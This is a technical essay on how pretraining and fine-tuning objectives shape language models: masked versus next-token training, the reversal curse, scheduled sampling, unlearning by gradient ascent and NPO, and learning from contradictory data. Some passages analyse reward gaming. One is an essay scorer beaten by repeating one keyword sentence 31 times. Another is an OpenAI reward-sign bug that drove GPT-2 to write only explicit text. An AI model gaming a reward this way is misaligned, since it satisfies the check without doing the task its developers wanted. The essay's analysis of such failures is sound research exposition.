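An encoder turns a text into vectors that other programs use to classify it, search it or find answers in it. It does not have to generate text, so there is no obvious reason to train it from left to right, and for years developers relied on masked prediction. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, using 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, models of the same size and architecture saw the same 100 billion tokens of English web text in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on twelve datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds. The table gives average scores for two model sizes, with 40% of tokens hidden in masked training.

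| Task | Next-token, 610M | Masked, 610M | Next-token, 1B | Masked, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 83.6 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 42.1 | 62.8 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Retrieving documents | 76.2 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

Masked training was better overall, but its advantage varied greatly by task. Most of the gap in finding answers comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the smaller next-token model scored 0.4 and its masked counterpart scored 39.9. On SQuAD, a more conventional test of the same skill, they scored 69.4 and 77.8. The comparison also reflects more than the choice of targets, because all the models used two-sided attention during fine-tuning, and the next-token models had at most 1,000 steps to learn to use words to their right.

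The ranking was different early in training. After 2,000 steps, or nearly 5 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 47.8 on retrieval and the masked model scored 30.6. The masked model had caught up by step 20,000. The next-token model probably led at first because it had a target to predict at every position, while the masked model had one at 40% of positions.

This suggests using the objectives in sequence, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that it works. With the total held at 42,000 steps, 10,000 steps of next-token prediction followed by 32,000 of masked prediction raised the classification score from 87.0 to 87.9. In a separate experiment, they gave finished models more masked training. The models that had started with next-token prediction ended up ahead on classification and about level on retrieval and finding answers.

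*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) applied the idea to adapting existing encoders to medical text. Some models continued with masked prediction throughout, while others switched to next-token prediction and then returned to masked prediction for a tenth as many tokens. With the same data and computation, the detour raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points on eight French tasks and by 0.3 to 0.8 points on eleven English ones. The French starting model had seen little medical text, which may be why it gained more.

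The next-token phase changed the network in a way that later masked training did not undo. When Touchent and de la Clergerie repeated the French experiment with the eight layers nearest the input frozen during that phase, the benefit disappeared. It remained when they froze seven middle layers instead. This is good evidence that the benefit depends on changes to the early layers, but weaker evidence about why. They attribute the benefit to the larger number of targets in next-token training, and another of their tests is consistent with that explanation. They hid a medical fact in a long document, and a classifier using the encoder's output detected it 62% of the time with the next-token phase and 52% of the time without it.

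Switching objectives is not always worthwhile. Touchent and de la Clergerie cite a 2025 study by Weller and colleagues, who trained matched pairs of models on up to 1.7 trillion tokens and then continued training each on the other's objective. Even after 50 billion tokens of the new objective, the switched models still performed worse than models that had used it from the start.

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, may depend less on the direction of training. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on the error of left-to-right and masked models. As the training data grow, both bounds shrink at the same rate. In experiments on learning simple functions, a masked model performed about as well as a left-to-right one. But the theory treats the examples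 as independent draws whose order carries no information, so it leaves out the dependence on neighbouring words that slows down masked diffusion on real text.

### Diffusion models on small datasets

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a next-token model and a masked diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, for 20,000 steps each on the same hardware. The next-token model reached its lowest validation loss at step 14,000, after four to five passes over the data, and then its loss rose. The diffusion model's loss was still falling at step 20,000. The two losses measure different things, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

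The diffusion model's stories also had more varied openings. Of 1,000 stories from the next-token model, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening. The diffusion model's stories contained more grammatical errors, but 93.4% of them had a unique five-word opening. Vicentino attributes the difference in openings to the order of writing, since a left-to-right model commits to the most probable opening before it generates anything else.

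The sampling methods are at least as plausible an explanation. The program for the next-token model sharpened the probabilities and discarded the least likely tokens, up to about a tenth of the total probability. If "Once" begins nine stories in ten, this discarding alone makes it begin all of them. The program for the diffusion model flattened the probabilities at the start and penalised repetition. Such stories also usually begin with "Once upon a time", so a model that opens with it is following its data. Beyond the openings, the differences were small, with 27.5% of word pairs distinct in the next-token stories and 29.7% in the diffusion stories. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each result comes from a single training run.

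The finding about repeated data has better support. When a model makes many passes over a small dataset, it starts to memorise the text, and random masking may counteract this by hiding different tokens on each pass. Studies from 2025 found that diffusion models reached a lower loss than next-token models when data were scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the next-token models in those studies did worse simply because they lacked protection against memorising. The usual protection is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step.

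When trained on 100 million distinct tokens with the customary weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.60, and a next-token model of the same size reached 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the next-token model's to 3.42. Most of the reported advantage of diffusion therefore came from comparing it with a next-token baseline that had too little weight decay. The small remaining difference doesn't show that next-token prediction is better, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss.

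Masking still helped a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second term to the next-token loss that trains the model to predict the next token from a context with some tokens hidden at random. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this lowered the ordinary validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct training data, though each training step takes more computation.

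### Targets with no linguistic purpose

The objectives so far hide different tokens, but the model always predicts the missing ones. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022), Alajrami and Aletras changed what the model predicts. They trained versions of BERT on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. One version predicted hidden words, and another detected words that had been moved or replaced. Three more also received text with hidden words, but one predicted each hidden word's first character, one predicted the sum of its character codes modulo 5, and one predicted a random number from 0 to 4.

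The character codes in "panda" add up to 516, so the target is 1, and those in "lion" add up to 434, so the target is 4. A person could guess the target from the sentence only by first guessing the word. The table gives each model's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on those tasks. It also gives the accuracy of probes for three properties of a sentence: its top-level grammatical structure, whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, and whether the object is singular or plural.

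| Target | GLUE | Structure | Swapped words | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 79.8 | 76.9 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| Moved or replaced words | 79.8 | 83.6 | 91.3 | 84.5 |
| First character | 76.7 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| Character codes modulo 5 | 75.2 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| Random number | 56.4 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 70.3 |

Models trained to predict arbitrary targets score three to five points lower on GLUE than models trained to predict the hidden word, but they do almost as well on the probes, and sometimes better. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that training data and model size may matter more than the objective.

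A narrower conclusion fits the results better. The first character and the character code are both functions of the hidden word. The best prediction for a class c is therefore

p(c | z) = Σ p(w | z), summed over the words w in class c

and a model can estimate these sums well only by working out which words fit the gap. The target doesn't separate "panda" from "penguin" when the first letter is all that counts. But both words also appear as visible context for other gaps, where it pays to distinguish them. An odd target thus preserves most of the pressure to learn about language, as long as it depends on the hidden word.

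A random number doesn't depend on the text, so the best prediction is one fifth for each class in every context. This gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, which no knowledge of English can lower. The model trained this way did much worse, but its probe scores were above those of an untrained BERT from an earlier study. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that it picked up some information about which words occur together, but it is hard to see how the labels could have taught it that. Fine-tuning probably explains much of its GLUE score. In the smallest network they tried, random labels gave an average of 68.1, compared with 74.7 for masked prediction.

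Similar probe scores also don't make the models interchangeable. A model that outputs first characters or remainders can't fill a gap with a word, no matter how much grammatical information its activations contain. The choice of target affects what a network can do without further training more than it affects what the network represents.

### Facts that a model can recall in only one order

The choice of context can have much larger effects than these. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, on invented facts such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that contained the description. When asked for the description given the name,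 its accuracy was 0.1%. When the name came first in training, accuracy was 50.0% for questions in the trained order and 0.0% for questions in the reverse order.

When given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Using larger models, trying other settings and adding extra facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

The loss explains why. For a document that reads "A is B", it is

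−ln p(A) − ln p(is | A) − ln p(B | A is)

A question in the reverse order depends on p(A | B is), which does not appear in this sum. A model that completes "B is" with A and a model that completes it with a random name have the same loss on the document. If every context had its own scores, the gradient for the context "B is" would be zero. Bayes' rule does not determine p(A | B is) either, because it relates the probabilities of A and B within the string "A is B". "B is A" is a different string, and a model can give the two strings unrelated probabilities.

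In a real network, contexts share weights, so training on one order could in principle affect the other. In the simplest case, though, the model is a table Y whose entry Y(t, s) records how strongly a visible token s supports the target t. Left-to-right training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A), but predicting A from B depends on Y(A, B), a separate entry. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simplified one-layer transformer behaves this way, with the forward probability approaching 1 while the reverse probability never rises above chance.

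The same reasoning explains why models can reverse a fact stated in the prompt. Documents often mention something in both orders, such as by naming the first woman in space and later referring to her by that description. A model lowers its loss on the second mention by using the first, so it gets practice at reversing facts within a context.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Base models from Meta's Llama family, which had not been trained to avoid such questions, showed the same asymmetry.

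### Reversed text and two-sided context

The most direct remedy is to supply the missing order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their original order. The backward version of the example would read "*Abyssal Melodies* of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne", so the model must predict the composer from the work. These models did far better than standard ones on reversed questions when trained with the same amount of computation. Collecting more ordinary text is a poor substitute, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order however large the collection.

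Masked training is another option, since it can hide A and leave B visible. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT is immune to the reversal curse, and several later studies found that it affects masked diffusion models much less than next-token models. The usual explanation is that these models learn to predict in both directions.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this explanation leaves out a step. Masking "A is B" can train the model to predict A from "(gap) is B", but the reverse question requires predicting A from "B is (gap)". The loss on "A is B" does not include the probability of A in "B is (gap)" either, so something else has to connect the two predictions.

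In their one-layer model, the connection is the table Y. The score of A at the gap includes the term

α · Y(A, B)

where α is the attention that the gap pays to B. Training on "(gap) is B" raises Y(A, B), and "B is (gap)" uses the same entry. If α is 0.5 in both arrangements and training raises the entry by 1, the score of A rises by 0.5 in both. The transfer works only if the network stores the link between A and B independently of their positions and still attends to B when B is on the other side.

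Jeon and colleagues tested this with pairs of letters that appeared in only one order during training. In sequences of ten tokens, a one-layer diffusion model restored the right letter 99.3% of the time in the trained order and 43.1% of the time in reverse. A one-layer next-token model scored 99.8% and 0%. They then changed only how the network represents position, keeping the masked objective. Reverse accuracy fell to 11.5% with a scheme that adds position to the stored content of each token, and rose to 99.8% with ALiBi, where position only adds a fixed bias to the attention scores.

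The same objective on the same data thus produced almost no transfer or almost perfect transfer, depending on a detail of the architecture. Next-token training does not push a network to learn the reverse order, while masked training makes learning it possible but does not guarantee it.

The theory covers only one layer, but LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, behaved similarly. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned it on statements about parents and children in one order, the probability it assigned to the correct answer to the reverse question rose steadily but stayed below the forward probability. Their account concerns links between words and does not explain how a model learns that "child" and "parent" are inverse relations. If training on "Alice's child is Bob" strengthens the link from Bob to Alice, it could also make "Alice" a more likely answer to "Who is Bob's child?"

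## What makes a training objective coherent?

A model minimises the next-token or masked prediction loss by giving hidden tokens their true probabilities, which is what developers want. Other objectives can look just as sensible but have a minimiser that nobody wants, or none at all. Developers can often discover this before training by working out what minimises the objective and checking whether they want that behaviour.

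Finding the optimum of a cross-entropy objective takes little more than counting how often each target occurs in each context. For a reward, it means finding the answers with the highest score. In the earlier example, a program checks an essay for three keywords and more than 30 sentences. One sentence containing all three keywords, repeated 31 times, earns full marks.

Training can be relied on to teach the wanted behaviour only if six conditions hold:

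1. A minimum exists, in the sense that the loss has a floor and training can approach it.
2. The minimum lies at the wanted behaviour.
3. The target depends on the input, unlike the random numbers that Alajrami and Aletras used as targets.
4. The model cannot simply copy the target from the input, which is why next-token prediction needs a causal mask.
5. Training examples with conflicting targets differ in something the model can see, since otherwise it can learn only how often each target occurs.
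6. In training on rewards, different attempts at the same task get different scores, since equal scores give no reason to make one attempt more likely than another.

A loss can have a lower bound that no model reaches. If "thanks" always follows "So long and", cross-entropy approaches zero as the model's probability for "thanks" approaches 1, but softmax never produces exactly 1. This is harmless because the gradient also approaches zero, so the model barely changes.

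The check also applies only to the point training would eventually reach. A real run stops long before that, so an objective with its minimum in the wrong place can still improve a model for a while.

### Scheduled sampling

Under teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each token from the true preceding text, but when it generates text it must continue from its own output, so it gets no practice in continuing after a mistake. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposes giving the model this practice by randomly showing it, at each position, either the true previous token or one sampled from its own predictions. Early in training the model sees mostly true tokens, and the share of its own tokens then grows on a fixed schedule.

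When a token sampled from the model replaces one in the input, the target remains the next token of the original text. Suppose the text is "The zookeeper fed the panda" and the model samples "old" in place of "zookeeper". The target for the third word is still "fed", so training makes "fed" more probable after "The old".

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, worked out what this does to the minimum. He considered texts of two tokens, x₁ and x₂. Let P be the probabilities in the data, Q the model's probabilities and ε the chance that the model sees the true first token. When it does, the best prediction of the second token is P(x₂ | x₁), as in ordinary training. When it sees its own sample instead, that sample has no connection with the true second token, so the best prediction is the overall frequency P(x₂). The model cannot tell the two situations apart. If it already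 has the right frequencies for the first token, its best prediction is therefore a mixture:

Q(x₂ | x₁) = ε P(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − ε) P(x₂)

For example, suppose that the data consist of "aa" and "bb" in equal numbers, and that the program replaces half of the first tokens with the model's samples. Half of those samples happen to match the token they replace. The model then sees these examples:

| First token shown | Target | Share of examples |
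|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3/8 |
| a | b | 1/8 |
| b | b | 3/8 |
| b | a | 1/8 |

Under scheduled sampling, the target after "a" is "a" three times out of four, so the best prediction gives "a" a probability of 0.75. A model that writes with these probabilities produces "ab" or "ba" a quarter of the time, although neither pair occurs in the data. Ordinary next-token training has its minimum at a model that never produces these pairs. Under scheduled sampling, that model has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to a quarter of the targets. Even a model that repeats the first token with a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.16 on the second token, compared with 0.56 for the model that is wrong a quarter of the time.

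If the program replaces every first token, ε is zero and the best prediction is 0.5 for each token, whatever came first. The model then ignores the first token, and half of its pairs are wrong. In longer texts, Huszár argues, the method pushes a model to learn which tokens are common at each position, regardless of what came before. A recurrent network would need its memory only to count positions. More data would not help, because the model that minimizes the loss is the wrong one. Each prediction still gets a logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, but the method fails because it pairs targets with contexts they did not follow.

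Yet the method worked. Bengio and colleagues used it in the winning entry in the 2015 MSCOCO image-captioning contest. In their own tests, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Huszár speculated that training had stopped before it converged, and that the improvement was a coincidence of when it stopped, the random restarts, the structure of the model and the schedule for ε.

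Some of the results in the original paper fit his analysis. A captioning model that saw only its own samples from the start of training scored 11.2. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from the random tokens an untrained model produces. That is probably part of the explanation, but this training would also not reward the model for using earlier words, even after it had improved. Another version replaced true words with words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and scored 29.2, so noise in the context was enough to produce about a fifth of the gain without the model's own mistakes.

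The picture probably also helped scheduled sampling work for captioning. A captioning model receives the picture along with the earlier words, so if it ignores those words, it loses only the information they add to the picture. If the input determined every word, P(x₂ | x₁) and P(x₂) would be the same for a given input, and the mixture would be correct for any ε. Parsing comes close to this, because most sentences have only one correct grammatical tree. Scheduled sampling raised the parsing score from 86.5 to 88.1.

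Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the prediction that models trained with scheduled sampling neglect their context. They trained translation models in the ordinary way, fine-tuned them with scheduled sampling, and estimated how much each predicted word depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. After scheduled sampling, the models relied more on the source and less on the translation so far. They also compared translations in which the model continued from its own words with translations in which it always saw the correct earlier words. The table gives BLEU scores for a transformer translating German into English.

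| Training | Own earlier words | Correct earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |

Correct earlier words raised the ordinary model's score by nearly 2 points and lowered the other's by nearly 5. Korakakis and Vlachos still consider the shift towards the source good for translation, because the source sentence is always right and the model's own words often aren't. They treat the drop as a case of forgetting. When they penalized changes to the weights that matter most for correct contexts, the score with the model's own words rose from 34.65 to 35.19. An open-ended story has no source sentence, so relying less on earlier words would do more damage there.

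Researchers still replace correct text in the context with the model's own output during training. *Reason2Decide* (2025) trains a model to label a clinical note or biomedical question and justify the label, and gradually replaces the correct label in the context with the model's own. If the target justification stays the same when the label changes, a model that minimises the loss will rely on the label less than it should, and may justify an answer it did not give.

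Huszár himself thought the problem with ordinary training was instead the direction of the KL divergence. With the same data and a model too weak to connect the two tokens, minimising the divergence from the data to the model, as cross-entropy does, makes the model write all four pairs equally often, so half of its output never occurs in the data. Minimising the divergence from the model to the data makes it always write "aa", or always "bb". The divergence is 0.69 in both cases. A model with enough capacity would match the data under either objective, but a limited one must either write things that never occur in the data or leave out things that do. Huszár preferred leaving things out if the model has to produce realistic text. He conceded that minimising the divergence from the model to the data is impractical, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes.

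### Gradient ascent on text to forget

A developer may want to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a trained model. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without that material, but retraining a large model is usually too expensive. The substitute that needs the least compute is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the cross-entropy loss on the text to be forgotten, whereas normal training lowers it.

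Cross-entropy has a lower bound but no upper bound, since it grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. Negated cross-entropy therefore has no lower bound, so training to minimize it has no best model to converge to.

The gradient makes this worse. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. Its size is 0.05 when a memorised token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.999 once that probability has fallen to 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on text that the model can no longer reproduce, whereas ordinary training slows down as it succeeds. Because the same weights produce everything else the model writes, these pushes also damage its predictions on unrelated text.

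Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a test with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first learned about all the authors and then had to forget some of them. The researchers used a statistical test to compare it with a model that had never seen the authors it had to forget. The test's p-value, called forget quality, is close to 1 when the test detects no difference between the models, and the researchers counted values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

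When gradient ascent targeted 5% of the authors for removal, the model's performance on other tasks quickly fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell. The model's KL divergence from its starting point grew rapidly, and its answers turned into gibberish. With only 1% of the authors to remove, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped drastically. Also training on the authors to keep did not prevent the decline. In the larger tasks, forget quality never reached 0.05.

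Forget quality rises and then falls because of the objective. A model that has never read about an author still gives a plausible answer some probability, so its loss on the answer is finite. Gradient ascent keeps raising the loss past that value, until the answer is far less probable than it would be for a model that had never read about the author. Stopping at the right moment would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when that moment comes.

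### A bounded loss for forgetting

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts a floor under the loss. It adapts a method of training on pairs of better and worse answers by keeping only the worse answer, which here is the one to forget. If p is the probability that the model now gives to this answer and p₀ is the probability it gave at the start, the loss is the average of

(2/β) ln[1 + (p / p₀)^β]

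where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is (2/β) ln 2. As p approaches zero, the loss approaches zero and can fall no further.

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

2 (p / p₀)^β / [1 + (p / p₀)^β]

which shrinks as the model forgets. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less probable and to 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less probable. With β = 0.1, the weights at those points are still 0.89 and 0.77. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

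They also prove, for a simple classifier, that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so the drift under NPO is far slower but never stops. As a rough illustration, suppose that each step lowers ln p by 1 under gradient ascent and by the weight above under NPO with β = 1. After 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered ln p by 10, 100 and 1,000, and NPO has lowered it by about 3.0, 5.3 and 7.6.

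On TOFU, this kept forget quality on a plateau for several epochs. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with simultaneous training on the other authors kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's other abilities. With more weight on the authors to keep, it also exceeded 0.05 for forgetting 50% and 90% of all the authors.

Training on data about the authors the model should remember also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The formula supports this idea, because every model that gives the forgotten answers zero probability has the same NPO loss, whether it replaces them with sensible wrong answers or with one endlessly repeated symbol. The loss has a lower bound, but it reaches that bound at zero probability, whereas an ideal model would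 still give those answers some probability. The loss also contains no target for what the model should write instead.

### Remaining faults of NPO

Later work found the kinds of damage one would expect from this. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on questions about hazardous biology. Models trained with NPO lost much of their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, and some of their answers consisted of repeated, abnormal tokens. These models put nearly all of the probability for an answer's first token on a few candidates, often rare or irrelevant ones.

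The same models very often chose "I don't know" when it was added as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. This was because training had made the letters of the usual four options less likely, which made the fifth letter more likely, and not because the models recognised their ignorance. When Gu and colleagues replaced "I don't know" with a remark about liking the weather in California, the models chose the remark about as often. When the options were shuffled, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the remark about the weather 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

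In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that NPO remains unstable and harms a model's other abilities because it is still weighted gradient ascent. Their results on TOFU support only part of this. Neither method did much harm to the general performance of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was 0.635 before forgetting, 0.633 after gradient ascent and 0.632 after NPO. Both methods did worse at forgetting, with a forget quality of only 0.007 for NPO and 0.014 for gradient ascent.

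They avoid maximising a loss altogether. They first train a copy of the model to memorise the unwanted text even better, while a KL term keeps its predictions on other text close to the original. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = original weights + α (original weights − memorising weights)

The memorising stage is ordinary training on a loss with a lower bound, so the loss cannot fall indefinitely. The developer sets the size of the reverse step with α. The best version of the method reached a forget quality of 0.068, just above the threshold of 0.05. Without the refinements in that version, forget quality improved as α rose to 4 and got worse at 8. The memorising stage therefore has a coherent objective, but the check does not cover the reverse step, and a developer has to find a good α by trial and error.

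Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, instead moves the minimum to a finite place. The method measures the model's loss on similar text that it has never seen and uses the results to set a target range from a to b for each text to forget. If s is the current loss on that text, the new objective is

h(a − s) + γ h(s − b)

where h(u) is close to zero when u is well below zero and close to u when u is well above it. The first term pushes the loss up when it is below the range, and the second, with its own weight γ, pulls it down when it is above. Suppose the range is 1.4 to 2.2. With the settings that Yao used for news articles, the upward push has a strength of 0.98 when the loss is 0.4 and 0.08 when it is 1.8. When the loss is 3.0, there is a downward pull of 0.48. Gradient ascent would push upwards with a strength of 1 at all three points.

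These small experiments show that a floor may matter little in a short run. In one 500-step run on TOFU with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent and NPO were almost indistinguishable. Both raised the loss from 1.00 to 1.56 on answers to forget and from 1.00 to 1.28 on answers to keep. The target range gave 1.57 and 1.22, about the same as gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the answers to keep. The target-range run also included some of that ordinary training, so the smaller increase in loss on the answers to keep cannot be attributed to the range alone.

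On news articles, the model often missed the range. After 50 steps, 56% of the validation texts were above it with one random seed, and 93% were below it with another. An objective can have a sensible minimum without a short training run ending there. Yao also points out that matching the loss of unseen text doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the information, since loss is only one measure of what the model can do with the text.

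### A flipped sign at OpenAI

OpenAI once reversed the sign of a reward by accident, and the outcome was quite different from that of gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of a loss on purpose. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages in a positive tone, with rewards based on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the worst-rated continuations earned the most. OpenAI had instructed raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that.

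According to OpenAI, flipping the sign of the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug that did this also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from the model it started as, in this case GPT-2. This explanation makes sense if the flipped reward already included the penalty. Flipping the whole sum would have rewarded the model for producing text unlike GPT-2's, such as gibberish. Flipping the penalty a second time restored its original effect. Training therefore favoured the worst-rated text that was still natural language.

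This objective was coherent, though its aim was wrong. It had a best answer, that answer depended on the passage being continued, and different continuations earned different rewards. Training could therefore proceed normally towards what OpenAI calls "maximally bad output". More careful raters would have made the result worse, since every low rating they gave to an explicit continuation increased its reward.

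The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The reward would have been a poor warning, because it should rise in a run with this problem as well as in a successful one. But the raters were reading the model's text during training. OpenAI suggested giving them something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

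## What does a model learn when the data do not fit the objective?

The flipped sign at OpenAI was a mistake in the objective. Training can fail in similar ways when the objective is ordinary next-token prediction and the data do not suit it. When the text contains contradictory answers to the same question, the model learns a mixture of them. When the answers have nothing to do with the question, it learns to guess or memorise, and when it can read the answers directly from its input, it learns to copy them.

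### Contradictory answers

Suppose that a text collection combines several sources, and that source s continues the context z with token x with probability r_s(x | z). The frequency of x after z in the whole collection is then

r(x | z) = Σ P(s | z) r_s(x | z), summed over the sources s

where P(s | z) is the share of the occurrences of z that come from source s. The minimiser of cross-entropy matches these frequencies, so it is a mixture of the sources in the proportions of the data. If half the copies of an arithmetic problem give the answer 12 and half give 15, the best model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It does not settle on 13.5, as a model would if training minimised the squared error of a single number.

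The proportions depend on the context, as they do for myths in forum posts and textbooks. If the answer 15 appears only in documents with a recognisable layout, the model can learn to predict 15 only in documents with that layout. It learns a mixture of contradictory answers only when the context does not indicate which one will follow.

A real model has limited capacity and training time, so it may favour one of the answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether it favours the correct one. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed a single false rule.

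For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have written and computed

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

with the sum running over the whole list. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies of its training text scores 50%, however long the list is. The table compares this share with pair accuracy, the more usual measure, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher average probability per token than one particular wrong solution. All figures are percentages.

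| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pair accuracy | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

Pair accuracy makes the preference for correct answers look much stronger than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over twelve wrong ones. Each wrong solution then has a probability of 0.05, so the correct solution is the more probable one in every pair, even though the model is more likely to write a wrong solution. The random errors in this corpus could take twelve forms on average, so pair accuracy was high even for models with no preference.

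In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov relied on this measure. He trained models on corpora with different numbers of false rules and found that pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two. When he measured the share on the same models, it was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. He therefore withdrew the claim that a model prefers the truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe. He also withdrew the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that consistent errors do worse than chance.

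The shares slightly below 50% for a single false rule come from length. The false solutions were a little shorter, and a shorter string tends to get a higher probability because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. When Krestnikov kept only problems with solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Small models also assign some probability to wrong strings that never occurred in training, so their very low shares with random errors do not indicate a preference for errors either. Even after training on a similar corpus with no false rule, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability on the list, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

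The 86-million-parameter model still shows a modest preference for correct answers over random errors. A second corpus, built by a different generator, gave 59.4% at the same model size. The preference probably arises because a model can learn a rule for the correct answers but has to memorise each random error separately. Krestnikov hoped to establish a version of this explanation based on data compression, but the two experiments he designed to test it did not support it.

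Another of his experiments suggests that predictability matters. The false answer was the correct product plus an offset, which the last digit of a number in the problem selected from a table of ten. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters can learn this lookup, and they gave the correct answer a share of only 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% with random errors and close to 50% with a single false rule. The models might have shifted towards the false system or just become less confident in the correct answer, since it still beat the particular false answer that the digit selected.

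Consistent errors also reduce accuracy more than random errors when a program always picks the most probable token. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a false rule. Random errors split their probability among many strings, so the correct answer can be the most probable with less than half of the total. A consistent error concentrates its probability on one answer, which becomes the most probable once it is more common than the correct one. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

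The work is a single-author preprint on small models and mostly artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. In one exception to the paper's pattern, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a derivation left the correct answer with 55.6% of the probability. Still, the main result with a single false rule matches the mixture formula's prediction, and a test on Wikipedia agreed with it. When half the paragraphs consistently replaced "France" with "Japan", "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on, models showed no preference for the true versions.

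### Random labels and random text

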